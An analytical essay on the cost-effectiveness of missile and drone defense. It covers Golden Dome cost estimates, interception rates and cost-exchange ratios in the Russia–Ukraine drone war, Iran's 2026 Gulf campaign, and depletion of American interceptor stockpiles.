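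Whether a missile defense is cost-effective at the margin can depend on a single technical assumption. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for small interceptors in orbit, would meet that test, assuming about 600 seconds between the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile and the release of its last warhead. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) used data from a space rocket built from the same missile to estimate that the SS-18's engines burned for only 245 to 264 seconds. Most of the warheads would have separated within another 100 seconds or so. With less time to reach the missile, an interceptor must start closer to it, so the defender needs many more in orbit. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also estimated that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Pebbles at a cost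 advantage of about 40 to 1, in which case the Soviets would not have needed to add missiles.

Costlow (2022) makes the best-developed case against Nitze's criterion in *A Curious Criterion*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, where he is an analyst. He accepts that interceptors usually cost more than the missiles they stop, but objects to rejecting a defense for that reason alone. The criterion assumes that the adversary knows the true cost ratio, wants to spend what it takes to defeat the defense, can afford to, and does not already believe its missiles can get through. Costlow doubts that all four assumptions often hold together. North Korea might have more urgent uses for the money, and Russian officials already say their missiles can defeat American defenses.

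Costlow also points out that nobody judges other weapons this way. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon able to sink it would surely cost far less, yet the United States keeps building carriers. If a defense stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the warheads. A defense able to stop 200 missiles would also take away an attacker's option of a small coercive attack. The attacker would have to send more than 200, and an attack that large might look like the start of an all-out first strike and bring a matching response.

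He is right that the criterion should not be a veto, especially against a poor adversary with few missiles. His comparison with carriers is weaker. A carrier is useful wherever nobody tries to sink it, while a missile defense exists to reduce the number of missiles that get through. If a rich adversary can restore that number cheaply, the defender is about as exposed as before, despite the spending.

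### Golden Dome

The United States is having this argument again over Golden Dome, the homeland missile defense that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for protection against all kinds of missiles, from major powers as well as smaller ones. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Interceptors in orbit, meant to hit missiles while their engines are burning, account for about 60 percent of the total.

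The budget office's figures, as quoted in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space*, allow a rough estimate of marginal cost. The space layer would consist of 7,800 satellites at an average of $22 million each. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so maintaining the layer for two decades would take about 30,000 satellites and cost $743 billion in total. The layer could engage ten intercontinental missiles at once, because most of the satellites would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment.

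That comes to about $74 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch. This is an average, and the marginal cost would be somewhat lower, because a larger program would spread its development costs and might build satellites more cheaply. Missiles launched hours apart or from distant places would also meet different satellites. But an adversary can launch its missiles together from one area, and Stein and colleagues found that the number of satellites then has to grow with the number of missiles. Even if each additional missile cost the adversary $1 billion, the ratio would be around 74 to 1.

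Other layers have a much lower marginal cost. The budget office's system also includes three sites with 60 large ground-based interceptors each and four sites with 48 SM-3 Block IIA interceptors each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. An SM-3 Block IIA costs close to $30 million, so firing two at a warhead costs about $60 million. But interceptors in these layers engage the attack after the missile has had time to release its warheads and decoys, the same problem that made Nike-X so expensive.

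Some missiles would be cheaper to stop from space than the budget office's figures imply. Stein and colleagues calculated that satellites able to engage a field of 34 Russian Sarmat missiles might initially cost only about $4 billion. They deliberately used a best-case price of $1.3 million per interceptor, and they counted an interception as successful even if most of the warheads had already separated. The same satellites would be far less useful against faster-burning missiles, and an adversary could launch cheap unarmed rockets to draw interceptors out of orbit.

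The Pentagon rejects the trillion-dollar figure. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, has said it will cost $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates probably describe different systems. In September 2026 he said the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes against national leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). A second stage, due by 2035, would use newer technology such as directed energy. At a Senate hearing that month, Senator Angus King concluded from the various cost estimates that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards." *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the budget office had received its first briefing from the program only five days before the hearing.

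Guetlein has also told lawmakers that the interceptors for hitting missiles during launch will not go into production unless they are affordable (Defense One, 2026). This condition is looser than Nitze's because it compares the cost of the defense with the American budget, not with what an adversary would spend to defeat it. That budget is uncertain. In November, the Republican-led appropriations committee slashed a $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026).

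The budget office judged that Russia or China could overwhelm its version of the system with the missiles they already have. This supports one of Costlow's objections, because a country that can already overwhelm the system has no military need to add missiles. The office warned that both countries might add them anyway, to be sure of staying ahead of the defense.

### The value of what an interceptor protects

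Defenders of expensive interceptors argue that their cost should be compared with the value of what they protect, not just with the cost of the weapon they destroy. Rumbaugh's example is the destroyer USS *Gravely*, which shot down a cruise missile near the Red Sea with its Phalanx gun. The shells probably cost less than the missile, so the cost-exchange ratio was favorable. But the gun has such a short range that the missile came within a mile of a $2 billion ship and its crew. Firing a more expensive interceptor earlier would have made the ship safer, despite the worse ratio.

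He adds that captains can use only what their ships carry. Navies load ships for the most dangerous threats they may meet, such as ballistic missiles, so a captain may have to use an expensive interceptor on a cheap drone. Cheaper short-range interceptors can protect the ship itself, but not merchant vessels spread over a wide area. The cost-exchange ratio also leaves out the value of the trade passing through the Red Sea, which was about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade in 2023.

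Mitchell makes the same case for ballistic missiles. Iran fired about 200 at Israel in October 2024. If a tenth had reached cities, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded there, and no cheap weapon could have stopped them. He agrees that nobody should keep firing Patriots at $500 drones, and wants cheaper layers of defense for those. But he worries that officials will apply the same reasoning to the expensive interceptors needed only against high-end threats.

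Both men are right about a single shot, as the radar example shows, but their argument weakens as the number of drones grows. The next table extends the example, assuming that each drone has an independent 30 percent chance of destroying the radar and that two interceptors always stop a drone.

| Drones sent | Attacker's cost | Cost of interceptors | Expected loss without defense |
|---|---|---|---|
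| 1 | $35,000 | $8 million | $30 million |
| 5 | $175,000 | $40 million | $83 million |
| 10 | $350,000 | $80 million | $97 million |
| 13 | $455,000 | $104 million | $99 million |
| 25 | $875,000 | $200 million | $100 million |

Each additional drone adds to the defender's spending on interceptors, while the loss from a destroyed radar stays the same, so from the thirteenth drone on it would be cheaper to lose the radar and buy another. If losing it would expose an entire base and bring the true loss to $1 billion, the defender could justify firing at up to about 125 drones. Those would cost the attacker less than $4.4 million, so a more valuable asset raises the break-even number of drones but does not remove the problem. Rumbaugh concedes the point for the Red Sea, writing that the United States cannot "play catch" with every Houthi missile over the long term. He sees air defense as a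 way to gain time to end the threat by some other means.

The attacker can also choose a different target, as the Soviets could in Kent's study. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimated that equipping one military base against small drones would cost about $74 million, plus $5 million a year. Protecting 100 bases would cost 100 times as much, because equipment at one base does not protect the others, while an attacker needs only enough drones for one weak spot. The same report puts the cost of simple protective structures, such as mesh screens, at under $400,000. These can protect a hangar or a bunker but not a whole base, and coordinated groups of drones can break through them. Some passive protection is cheap enough to buy first, as fallout shelters were in 1964.

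Shortage also changes the calculation. Using two interceptors costs $8 million when the crew can replace them, but when it can't, the cost is the damage they would have prevented later. A crew that fires its last pair to prevent an expected loss of $30 million has chosen badly if the next target is a ballistic missile that will do $100 million of damage. In that case the value of the protected asset, which Rumbaugh and Mitchell use to justify firing, is a reason not to fire.

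Mitchell also counts deterred attacks as a return on investment in air defense. Enemy bombers do not fly over American forward bases because air defenses would shoot them down. The effect is real but hard to measure, since an enemy may stay away for other reasons. Mitchell also writes that air defense pushes adversaries toward weapons they can fire from a distance, and one-way attack drones are among the cheapest of those. An estimate of the benefit of deterring bombers should therefore subtract the harm from any drone attacks that replace them.

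### Why cheaper defense need not calm a crisis

Making defense cheaper may not improve stability. Kent and Thaler found that a nationwide shield against nuclear missiles, on either side, would generally reduce first-strike stability.

A limited shield works best against a weakened enemy. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and whichever strikes first destroys 800 of the other's. A faces 200 warheads in return if it strikes first, but 1,000 if it waits and B strikes with everything. The table shows what happens as A builds a defense, counting A's losses as the number of warheads that land on it and using the threshold formula from Schelling's problem.

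| Warheads A's defense can stop | Land on A if A strikes first | Land on A if B strikes first | A should strike if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 190 | 990 | 0.19 |
| 150 | 50 | 850 | 0.06 |
| 600 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Striking first gains nothing |

A is never worse off for having the defense. But in the third row it stops three-quarters of a weakened retaliation and only 15 percent of a full attack, so it protects A far better if A strikes first than if A waits to be attacked. B can work this out too, which gives it more reason to fear that A will strike. Real leaders would consider more than the number of warheads, so a threshold of zero is unrealistic, but the direction of the change does not depend on the exact numbers.

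The second row covers an exception that Kent and Thaler allowed, a defense large enough to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power but too small to upset the balance between the superpowers. They thought the first phase of Reagan's program would have exceeded that level. At the other extreme, if both sides could stop everything, neither would gain by striking first. Reaching that point would mean passing through the middle rows, and Kent and Thaler considered effective bombers on both sides critical to any such transition, because bombers could still retaliate through a shield built to stop ballistic missiles.

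Cheaper interceptors would move a country down this table faster, which could make a crisis more dangerous for years before it made one safer. Some ways of saving money could add to the danger. Stein and colleagues considered space interceptors that fire 15, 30 or 45 seconds after detecting a launch. In their model of a fast-burning North Korean missile, each extra 15 seconds roughly doubled the number of satellites needed. The 15-second delay is therefore the cheapest, but it leaves practically no time for anyone to decide, and they warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch.

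Expensive defense is also dangerous because it makes attacking the launchers look cheaper. In Kent's figures, protecting 70 percent of American industry against each added Soviet missile cost more than ten times as much as the missile if the defense waited for missiles to arrive. It cost slightly less than the missile if American forces could also destroy clustered missiles in their silos. Mitchell similarly notes that modern air defense sensors can locate launch sites for other forces to strike. A government that cannot afford to shoot down thousands of drones has the same reason to hit them in their warehouses, and in a crisis it would have to do so before they took off.

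Whether defenses encourage a first strike depends largely on what they protect. Interceptors around bomber bases and command posts help a country retaliate after being attacked, so they reduce an enemy's gain from striking first, much as shelters do. Interceptors around cities or an invasion fleet can also protect an aggressor from its victim's remaining weapons. A country that had destroyed 400 of its enemy's 500 drones in a surprise attack would need to stop only the remaining 100, and cheap interceptors might make that possible.

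## Who pays more in the air war over Ukraine

Kent had to assume hit rates because nobody had ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at a defended country, but the air war over Ukraine has produced actual ones. Russia has launched tens of thousands of one-way attack drones since September 2022, and Ukraine's air force reports how many it stops. These figures come from one of the combatants and cover some costs much better than others, but they can be used to test the claim that cheap attack beats costly defense.

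### What Russia pays for each target

*Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers more than 19,000 missiles and drones that Russia launched between September 28, 2022, and December 28, 2024. Over 14,700 of them were one-way attack drones, mostly Shaheds. The study uses a dataset that Petro Ivaniuk compiled from the Ukrainian air force's social media posts.

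They put the price of a Shahed at $35,000, the midpoint between the lowest estimate they found ($20,000) and the $50,000 that Forbes Ukraine used. About 90 percent of the drones failed to reach their targets, mostly because Ukraine stopped them. The cost per target struck was therefore

$35,000 / 0.10 = $350,000

Russia's most cost-effective missile appeared to be the Kh-22, a cruise missile launched from bombers, which got through 94.6 percent of the time and cost around $1 million per target. Another weapon, which usually failed, still cost about a third as much per target.

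Missiles cost less than drones per pound of explosive delivered. A Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds and a Shahed about 110, so Russia paid roughly $450 for each pound that arrived by Kh-22 and $3,200 for each that arrived by Shahed. Drones are good value only against targets that a small warhead can wreck.

The $350,000 figure assumes that each drone costs $35,000. A British analyst who inspected a captured Shahed's parts in October 2022 thought it cost about $80,000, which would mean $800,000 per target, not far below the Kh-22. Decoys could make the true figure lower, because the data did not separate them from armed drones. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. If 40 of every 100 drones were decoys costing, say, $5,000 each, the hundred would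 cost $2.3 million instead of $3.5 million, and ten hits would cost $230,000 each.

CSIS could not calculate a cost-exchange ratio because the data did not show what Ukraine had used to stop each drone. It could have been anything from a Patriot interceptor to a burst from a heavy machine gun. CSIS also could not put a price on the drones' side effects, such as distracting air defense crews while missiles get through.

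### How Ukraine made defense cheaper

Early on, Ukraine relied heavily on cheap methods to counter the Shahed. Acoustic sensors detected the drones, and a shared digital map that could run on a tablet helped direct mobile gun crews toward them. Electronic warfare units also spoofed the drones by broadcasting false satellite-navigation signals, which made them misjudge their position and fly off course. A spoofing transmitter uses no ammunition, so while it works, diverting each additional drone costs almost nothing. Anokhin described how Russia responded by fitting antennas with as many as 16 elements, which are harder to fool.

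The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a regular monitor of the air war, found that Ukraine's interception rate fell from 98 percent in February 2025 to as low as 80 percent that October. The share of drones getting through therefore rose as much as tenfold, from 2 percent to as much as 20 percent. At $35,000 a drone, Russia's cost of getting one past the defenses fell from $1.75 million to as little as $175,000.

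By then Ukraine was building a new layer of defense from cheap interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no antidote to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes them as electric quadcopters connected to a network of radars, microphones and cameras. An operator launches one toward an incoming drone, and onboard machine vision guides it over the last stretch, so the operator needs less skill. The Sting, a common model, costs about $2,500. *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the price of some interceptors at less than half that.

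If a $2,500 interceptor succeeds 80 percent of the time, each kill takes 1.25 interceptors on average and costs

$2,500 / 0.80 = $3,125

The interceptor costs about 9 percent as much as a $35,000 Shahed, so the cost-exchange ratio is 1 to 11 in the defender's favor. When two Patriots are fired at the same drone, the ratio is 229 to 1 against the defender. Even if the cheaper interceptor succeeded only one time in ten, each kill would still cost less than a Shahed.

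Artem Veselov, who builds long-range strike drones and so has a commercial interest in the question, argues in Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026) that the costs of launching, crews and logistics should be added to the price of the interceptor before dividing by the chance of success. If these costs come to $2,000 per launch, a kill costs $5,625, still less than a sixth of the price of the Shahed.

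Interceptor drones began to work on a large scale in spring 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that the interceptors flew nearly 55 percent more missions in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), Russia launched 7,503 long-range drones in May, the most in any month of the war so far, but Ukraine stopped 91.5 percent of them. About 640 got through, fewer than the 722 in April, when Russia launched fewer drones.

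A rough repeat of the CSIS calculation with the April figures suggests that Russia paid about $390,000 per target hit, little more than in the earlier study. Ukraine stopped 89 percent of the drones, which implies about 6,600 launches, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation recorded 595 targets hit. The estimate assumes that drones costing $35,000 each made all of those hits. On these figures, the new interceptors had not made Russian attacks much more expensive than they were in 2022–24. They mainly allowed Ukraine to keep its interception rate near 90 percent against far larger attacks without spending heavily on missiles.

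### Russia's jet-powered reply

Russia received its first jet-powered drone, the Geran-3, in early 2025. It was essentially a Geran-2 with a small Chinese turbojet in place of the piston engine. According to Meduza, this roughly doubled its speed to 300–350 kilometers per hour but reduced its range and payload. Later jet models are faster. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, gave their top speed as 650 kilometers per hour in NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026).

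A drone detected 20 kilometers away arrives in almost seven minutes at 180 kilometers per hour, but in less than two at 650. Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the time mobile gun crews have to react can shrink from about a minute to as little as six seconds.

Faster drones also leave less time for a second shot. A crew with time to launch a second interceptor after the first misses can stop 96 percent of drones, using 1.2 interceptors per drone on average. A crew without that time must launch two at once to get the same protection, which raises the cost of a kill from $3,125 to about $5,200. These figures assume the interceptor can catch the drone. If it is too slow, its chance of success is close to zero, however low its price.

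According to Harasym and colleagues, Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In September it launched 2,730, and Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent of them. *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*, published by the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, puts production of the two newest models at 3,000 a month.

Estimates suggest that jet drones cost several times as much as the original Shahed, so they lose much of its price advantage. But they also raised Ukraine's costs. Stopping one can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that the jets threaten the cheap layer that keeps Ukraine's missile defenses affordable, though they do not defeat the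 missile defenses themselves.

How much the jet drones raised Ukraine's costs depends largely on what its pilots fire at them. Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said on December 6 that F-16 fighters were shooting down 40 percent of the jet drones and that air-to-air missiles were in short supply (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If each of those kills took one $1 million missile and interceptor drones made the rest at $3,125 each, the average kill would cost about $400,000. If the pilots could use a $25,000 weapon instead, the average would be about $12,000. At $140,000 per jet drone, four times the price of a Shahed, Ukraine would spend nearly three times what the drone cost Russia in the first case and about a twelfth in the second.

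Ukraine's interception rate rose through the autumn. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives 6,473 launches and 4,859 kills for October. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) adds up the air force's daily reports for November and finds 6,421 launches, including 2,809 jet drones, and 5,284 kills, including 2,062 jet drones. The table shows the interception rates and what they imply for Russia's costs, again assuming $140,000 for a jet drone and $35,000 for a propeller drone.

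| 2026 | Jet drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Russia's cost per jet drone that gets through | Russia's cost per propeller drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | No comparable figure | $310,000 | No comparable figure |
| October | 66% | 89% | $410,000 | $320,000 |
| November | 73% | 89% | $520,000 | $320,000 |
| Early December | At least 80% | 95–100% | At least $700,000 | At least $700,000 |

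The price of the jet drone is the least reliable figure here. If it cost only twice as much as a Shahed, every figure in the fourth column would be halved, and jets would have been the better buy in October and November. The upward trend would be the same at any fixed price.

The rates are also more useful than the totals, because Ukrainian agencies count differently. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists over 7,100 Shahed-type drones and decoys destroyed, more than the General Staff said Russia had launched. The ministry explicitly included decoys, which may explain part of the gap. December's rates come from a commander's summary at a press conference, but the General Staff reported similar rates for the last full week of November, with 77 percent of jets and 91 percent of other drones shot down. According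 to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, 255 jets still got through that week, compared with roughly 70 other drones.

### A ratio that changes every few months

The apparent advantage in the air war over Ukraine has shifted several times between attack and defense, so a cost-exchange ratio from any one month is weak evidence that either has a lasting advantage. In February 2025, when Ukraine was stopping 98 percent of drones, cheap drones could have looked like a waste of money. By that October, there was good reason to think attack was winning. Defense seemed to have the advantage again in May 2026, when it withstood the largest attacks of the war, but attack seemed to regain it in September, when almost half the jets got through.

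*Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, 2026) describes the next generation of Russian drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Russian documents show Moscow planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine has a faster interceptor, the Sting S, but Rakhmanin thinks designing such a weapon is easier than producing it cheaply in large numbers.

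The cycle has made both sides' weapons more expensive. Meduza suggests that the newest Gerans would be better described as small cruise missiles. To get through Ukraine's cheap defenses, Russia has moved partway back toward the kind of weapon the Shahed had undercut on price. If this continues, the attacker will still have an effective weapon but will be less able to afford the numbers that made the original drone so troublesome.

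An attacker can still benefit from the time the defender needs to catch up. Ukraine took about six months after Russia's first large use of jets to reach an 80 percent interception rate. The United Nations found that 95 percent more Ukrainian civilians died in October 2026 than in October 2025, although Russian ballistic missiles also contributed to the rise. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for not anticipating the jets, so better planning might have shortened the delay.

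Cheap defenses can also fail together if they depend on the same communications. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that restrictions on American satellite services in October showed how heavily Ukraine's drone defense relied on them. An interceptor that normally succeeds 80 percent of the time may almost never succeed when its communications fail.

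### The attacker chooses where to strike

Interception costs don't reflect the attacker's freedom to choose when and where to strike. That freedom helped make Nike-X so expensive, and it can also cancel much of the advantage of cheap interceptors.

If a country has ten regions too far apart to share interceptors during a raid, an attacker can buy 100 Shaheds for $3.5 million and send them all to any one region. Stopping them takes about 125 interceptors, which cost $312,500. The defender has to keep that many in every region, so it spends $3.1 million in total and loses almost all of its 1-to-11 cost advantage. With twelve regions, it would pay more than the attacker. It would also have to pay for crews and sensors, and for a larger reserve in each region in case more interceptors miss than expected.

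Russia faces this problem too, because Ukraine launches large numbers of drones at it. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) added up the Russian defense ministry's daily reports, which claim more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones shot down over 54 regions and nearby seas since the start of the year. The ministry reported about 19,000 in October and 15,800 in November. Yet Ukrainian strikes in November affected around 60 percent of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026).

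Neither figure comes from a neutral source. The Russian ministry does not publish how many drones Ukraine launches, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from its reports, and Owl Insight considers its data heavily manipulated. Militarnyi is a Ukrainian outlet, and a refinery "affected" by a strike may be running again within days. But the Russian case supports the argument about coverage, that a defender can shoot down hundreds of drones a day and still fail to protect a large industry spread across a very large country.

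### From attrition to a surprise attack

The defender's position in the ten-region example improves as the war goes on. The defender replaces only the interceptors it uses, about 125 per raid, while the attacker loses all 100 drones in each raid. After ten raids the attacker has spent $35 million and the defender about $6 million. The attacker's freedom to choose a target is therefore worth most at the beginning of the war, and figures gathered over years of nightly raids understate its value.

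Cost per target also matters less in an opening attack. In a long war, Russia cares whether a hit costs $350,000 or $700,000, because it wants to keep attacking every night. A government planning a single surprise strike on another country's bombers would pay ten times as much per target, and would care more about how many drones could arrive in the first hours, before the other side dispersed its aircraft. The largest Russian raid in November 2026 involved 707 drones, of which about 125 would have got through at that month's average interception rate.

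A country attacked by surprise would probably stop a smaller share of incoming drones than Ukraine does with the same equipment. Ukrainian crews expect an attack every night and have had years of practice, while a peacetime air force may have its interceptors in storage. But Russia needed years to learn how to build, launch and route drones in large numbers, and a country starting its first drone campaign might do much worse than Russia does now. Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases is a better guide to surprise attacks than the nightly attacks on cities, although it was a single operation.

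Russia's campaign also has a different aim from a disarming first strike. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* describes it as a classic punishment strategy, meant to weaken Ukraine's ability to fight and put pressure on its leaders and population. More than four years into the full-scale war, Ukraine was still hitting back. In mid-November 2026 the Russian defense ministry reported shooting down 1,441 Ukrainian drones in a single night. That supports the idea that drone forces can survive heavy attack and retaliate, which would reduce the gain from striking first. The evidence is not conclusive, because Ukraine built most of its long-range drone force during the war, knowing that Russia would try to destroy it.

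The jets suggest one reason an opening attack could do better than the average night. About 45 percent got through in September but only 20 percent by December, after Ukraine had learned how to fight them. A new kind of drone is most effective before the enemy has seen it, so a state that has one in secret has good reason to use it in large numbers as soon as war begins. That alone is no reason to start the war, because the drones, if they survive, will still be a surprise after the other side attacks first. A government comes under pressure to attack early when it believes that its secret is about to leak or that the enemy will soon have a counter. Such an attack would be preventive rather than preemptive.

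## How interceptor shortages create dangerous periods

A rich country can afford to shoot down cheap drones with expensive interceptors and still run out of interceptors. President Trump's defense request for fiscal year 2027 was $1.5 trillion. Firing two Patriots at each of 1,000 drones would cost $8 billion, about 0.5 percent of that request, but it would use up 2,000 interceptors, or about three years of production at the mid-2026 rate.

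How long a stockpile lasts depends on numbers rather than prices:

Days until empty = interceptors in stock / (interceptors fired per day − interceptors delivered per day)

Suppose a defender has 1,000 interceptors, receives two more each day, and fires two at each of 20 incoming missiles a day. It would run out in about 26 days. Halving the price of an interceptor would not make the stock last longer. Firing only one at each missile would make it last about 56 days, but more missiles would get through.

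A low stockpile of interceptors could make war more likely in two ways. A defender that cannot keep intercepting attacks might destroy the enemy's launch sites before they fire. Or a third country might attack while the stockpile is low, knowing that factories will eventually refill it.

### The Red Sea and the June 2025 war

American ships used about 200 SM-2 and SM-6 interceptors in roughly a year of defending Red Sea shipping against the Houthis, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. The 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 used interceptors much faster. Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. To help stop them, the United States reportedly fired about 80 ship-based SM-3s and more than 150 interceptors from THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an Army system that hits ballistic missiles at higher altitudes and longer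 ranges than Patriot.

The THAAD interceptors cost about $15 million each, or more than $2 billion in total, which the Pentagon could afford, but replacing them was harder. The United States had received 534, and its eight THAAD batteries hold 48 each, or 384 in total, which left 150 as reloads and spares. Twelve days of fighting had used the equivalent of that reserve. Deliveries to American forces had stopped in mid-2023, apparently because the production line had switched to foreign orders, and the Pentagon had no more scheduled until April 2027.

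### Iran's campaign in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against the Arab states of the Gulf, several of which host American bases. Figures in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* imply about 3,000 launches at those states from March 1 to March 8. Drones, mostly Shaheds, made up 71 percent of the launches. The United Arab Emirates faced 1,422 drones and 246 missiles, more than half the total.

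Emirati defenses stopped most of the drones and missiles. By March 2 the country's defense ministry had detected 689 drones and shot down 645, or 94 percent. It reported intercepting 161 of 174 ballistic missiles and said the other 13 had fallen into the sea. But a few drones still did serious economic damage. One started a fire at the Ruwais industrial complex, and the state oil company shut down a refinery there that normally handles 922,000 barrels a day. Another hit a fuel tank at Dubai's airport and halted flights. The crowded sky was also dangerous, and Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters.

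By the end of June, seven American service members had been killed in action and 417 had been wounded, according to *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Department of Defense Inspector General's report on the American campaign of that name. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, a July analysis for CSIS, Chris Park described interception rates as high but imperfect. Iranian attacks had damaged bases extensively without reducing the pace of American and allied operations.

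The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 7 and signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, but the truce soon collapsed. The White House says a new round of fighting began on July 7. Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) reported on November 2 that several days of talks with Qatari mediators had produced no breakthrough. By December 7, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), negotiations had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks.

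### How much a Shahed costs

Estimates of a Shahed's price still range from $20,000 to $80,000. Lara Korte reported a figure of roughly $50,000 in Stars and Stripes in July. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April study by Mark Cancian and Park, prices the American copy, the Low-Cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, at $35,000, but its 40-pound warhead weighs less than half as much as a Shahed's. These figures do not establish what Iran pays to build a Shahed in its own factories.

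The table shows how much the uncertainty matters. It assumes that each missile hits its target. It also assumes that an interceptor drone costs $3,000 and succeeds 60 percent of the time, in line with Ukrainian experience, so each kill costs $5,000.

| Weapon used against the Shahed | Cost per kill | Ratio if a Shahed costs $20,000 | Ratio if it costs $50,000 | Ratio if it costs $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
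| One Patriot | $4 million | 200 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| One AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 52 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| One AIM-9X air-to-air missile | $447,000 | 22 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Interceptor drones | $5,000 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 16 |

Across the full range of Shahed prices, every missile in the table is at a cost disadvantage, while the interceptor drone has a large advantage. The defender's choice of weapon therefore matters more than the Shahed's exact price.

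The same applies to what the Emirates spent for each dollar Iran spent on drones. At $35,000 each, the first week's 1,422 drones cost Iran about $50 million. If the Emirates had stopped them all with million-dollar missiles, they would have spent about $29 per Iranian dollar. If guns had stopped half of them at, say, $10,000 each, and missiles the other half, the figure would have been about $15. The Emirates used at least six kinds of air defense system, so a single ratio for the whole campaign depends heavily on assumptions about which system stopped which drones. These ratios also leave out the value of the refineries and airports that the interceptors protected.

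### What the United States has left

The size of American stockpiles is classified, so outside analysts estimate it. Cancian and Park start with deliveries listed in Pentagon budget documents, then subtract 5 percent for training and testing, as well as missiles used in earlier conflicts or sent to Ukraine. To estimate wartime use, they combine official figures with data from Gulf countries, the forces deployed, and past firing practices.

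In an April study, they estimated that American forces had fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots before the ceasefire, Fox News reported. By late July, they estimated that 759 to 827 Patriots remained, roughly a third of the prewar total. They also estimated that 234 to 278 of 452 THAAD interceptors remained.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Patriots | THAAD interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| April ceasefire | CSIS | About 55% used | Roughly half used |
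| Late July | Park | About 65% used | 38–48% used |
| Early August | Unnamed sources quoted by CNN | Roughly half used | Nearly 80% used |
| November | Al-Monitor | More than half used | Up to nearly 80% used |

The July figure for the prewar THAAD stock, 452 interceptors, was higher than the earlier delivery data implied. The 5 percent deduction reduces the 534 interceptors in those data to about 507, and subtracting the 150 fired in June 2025 leaves 357. The United States had also bought another 100 that it did not expect to start receiving until 2027. But Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* found that newer budget documents showed earlier orders already arriving, apparently because the Pentagon had moved its own deliveries ahead of its allies'. Adding those 100 before making the same deductions gives 452. The revision therefore probably reflects earlier deliveries, not American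 forces having fired fewer interceptors than analysts had thought.

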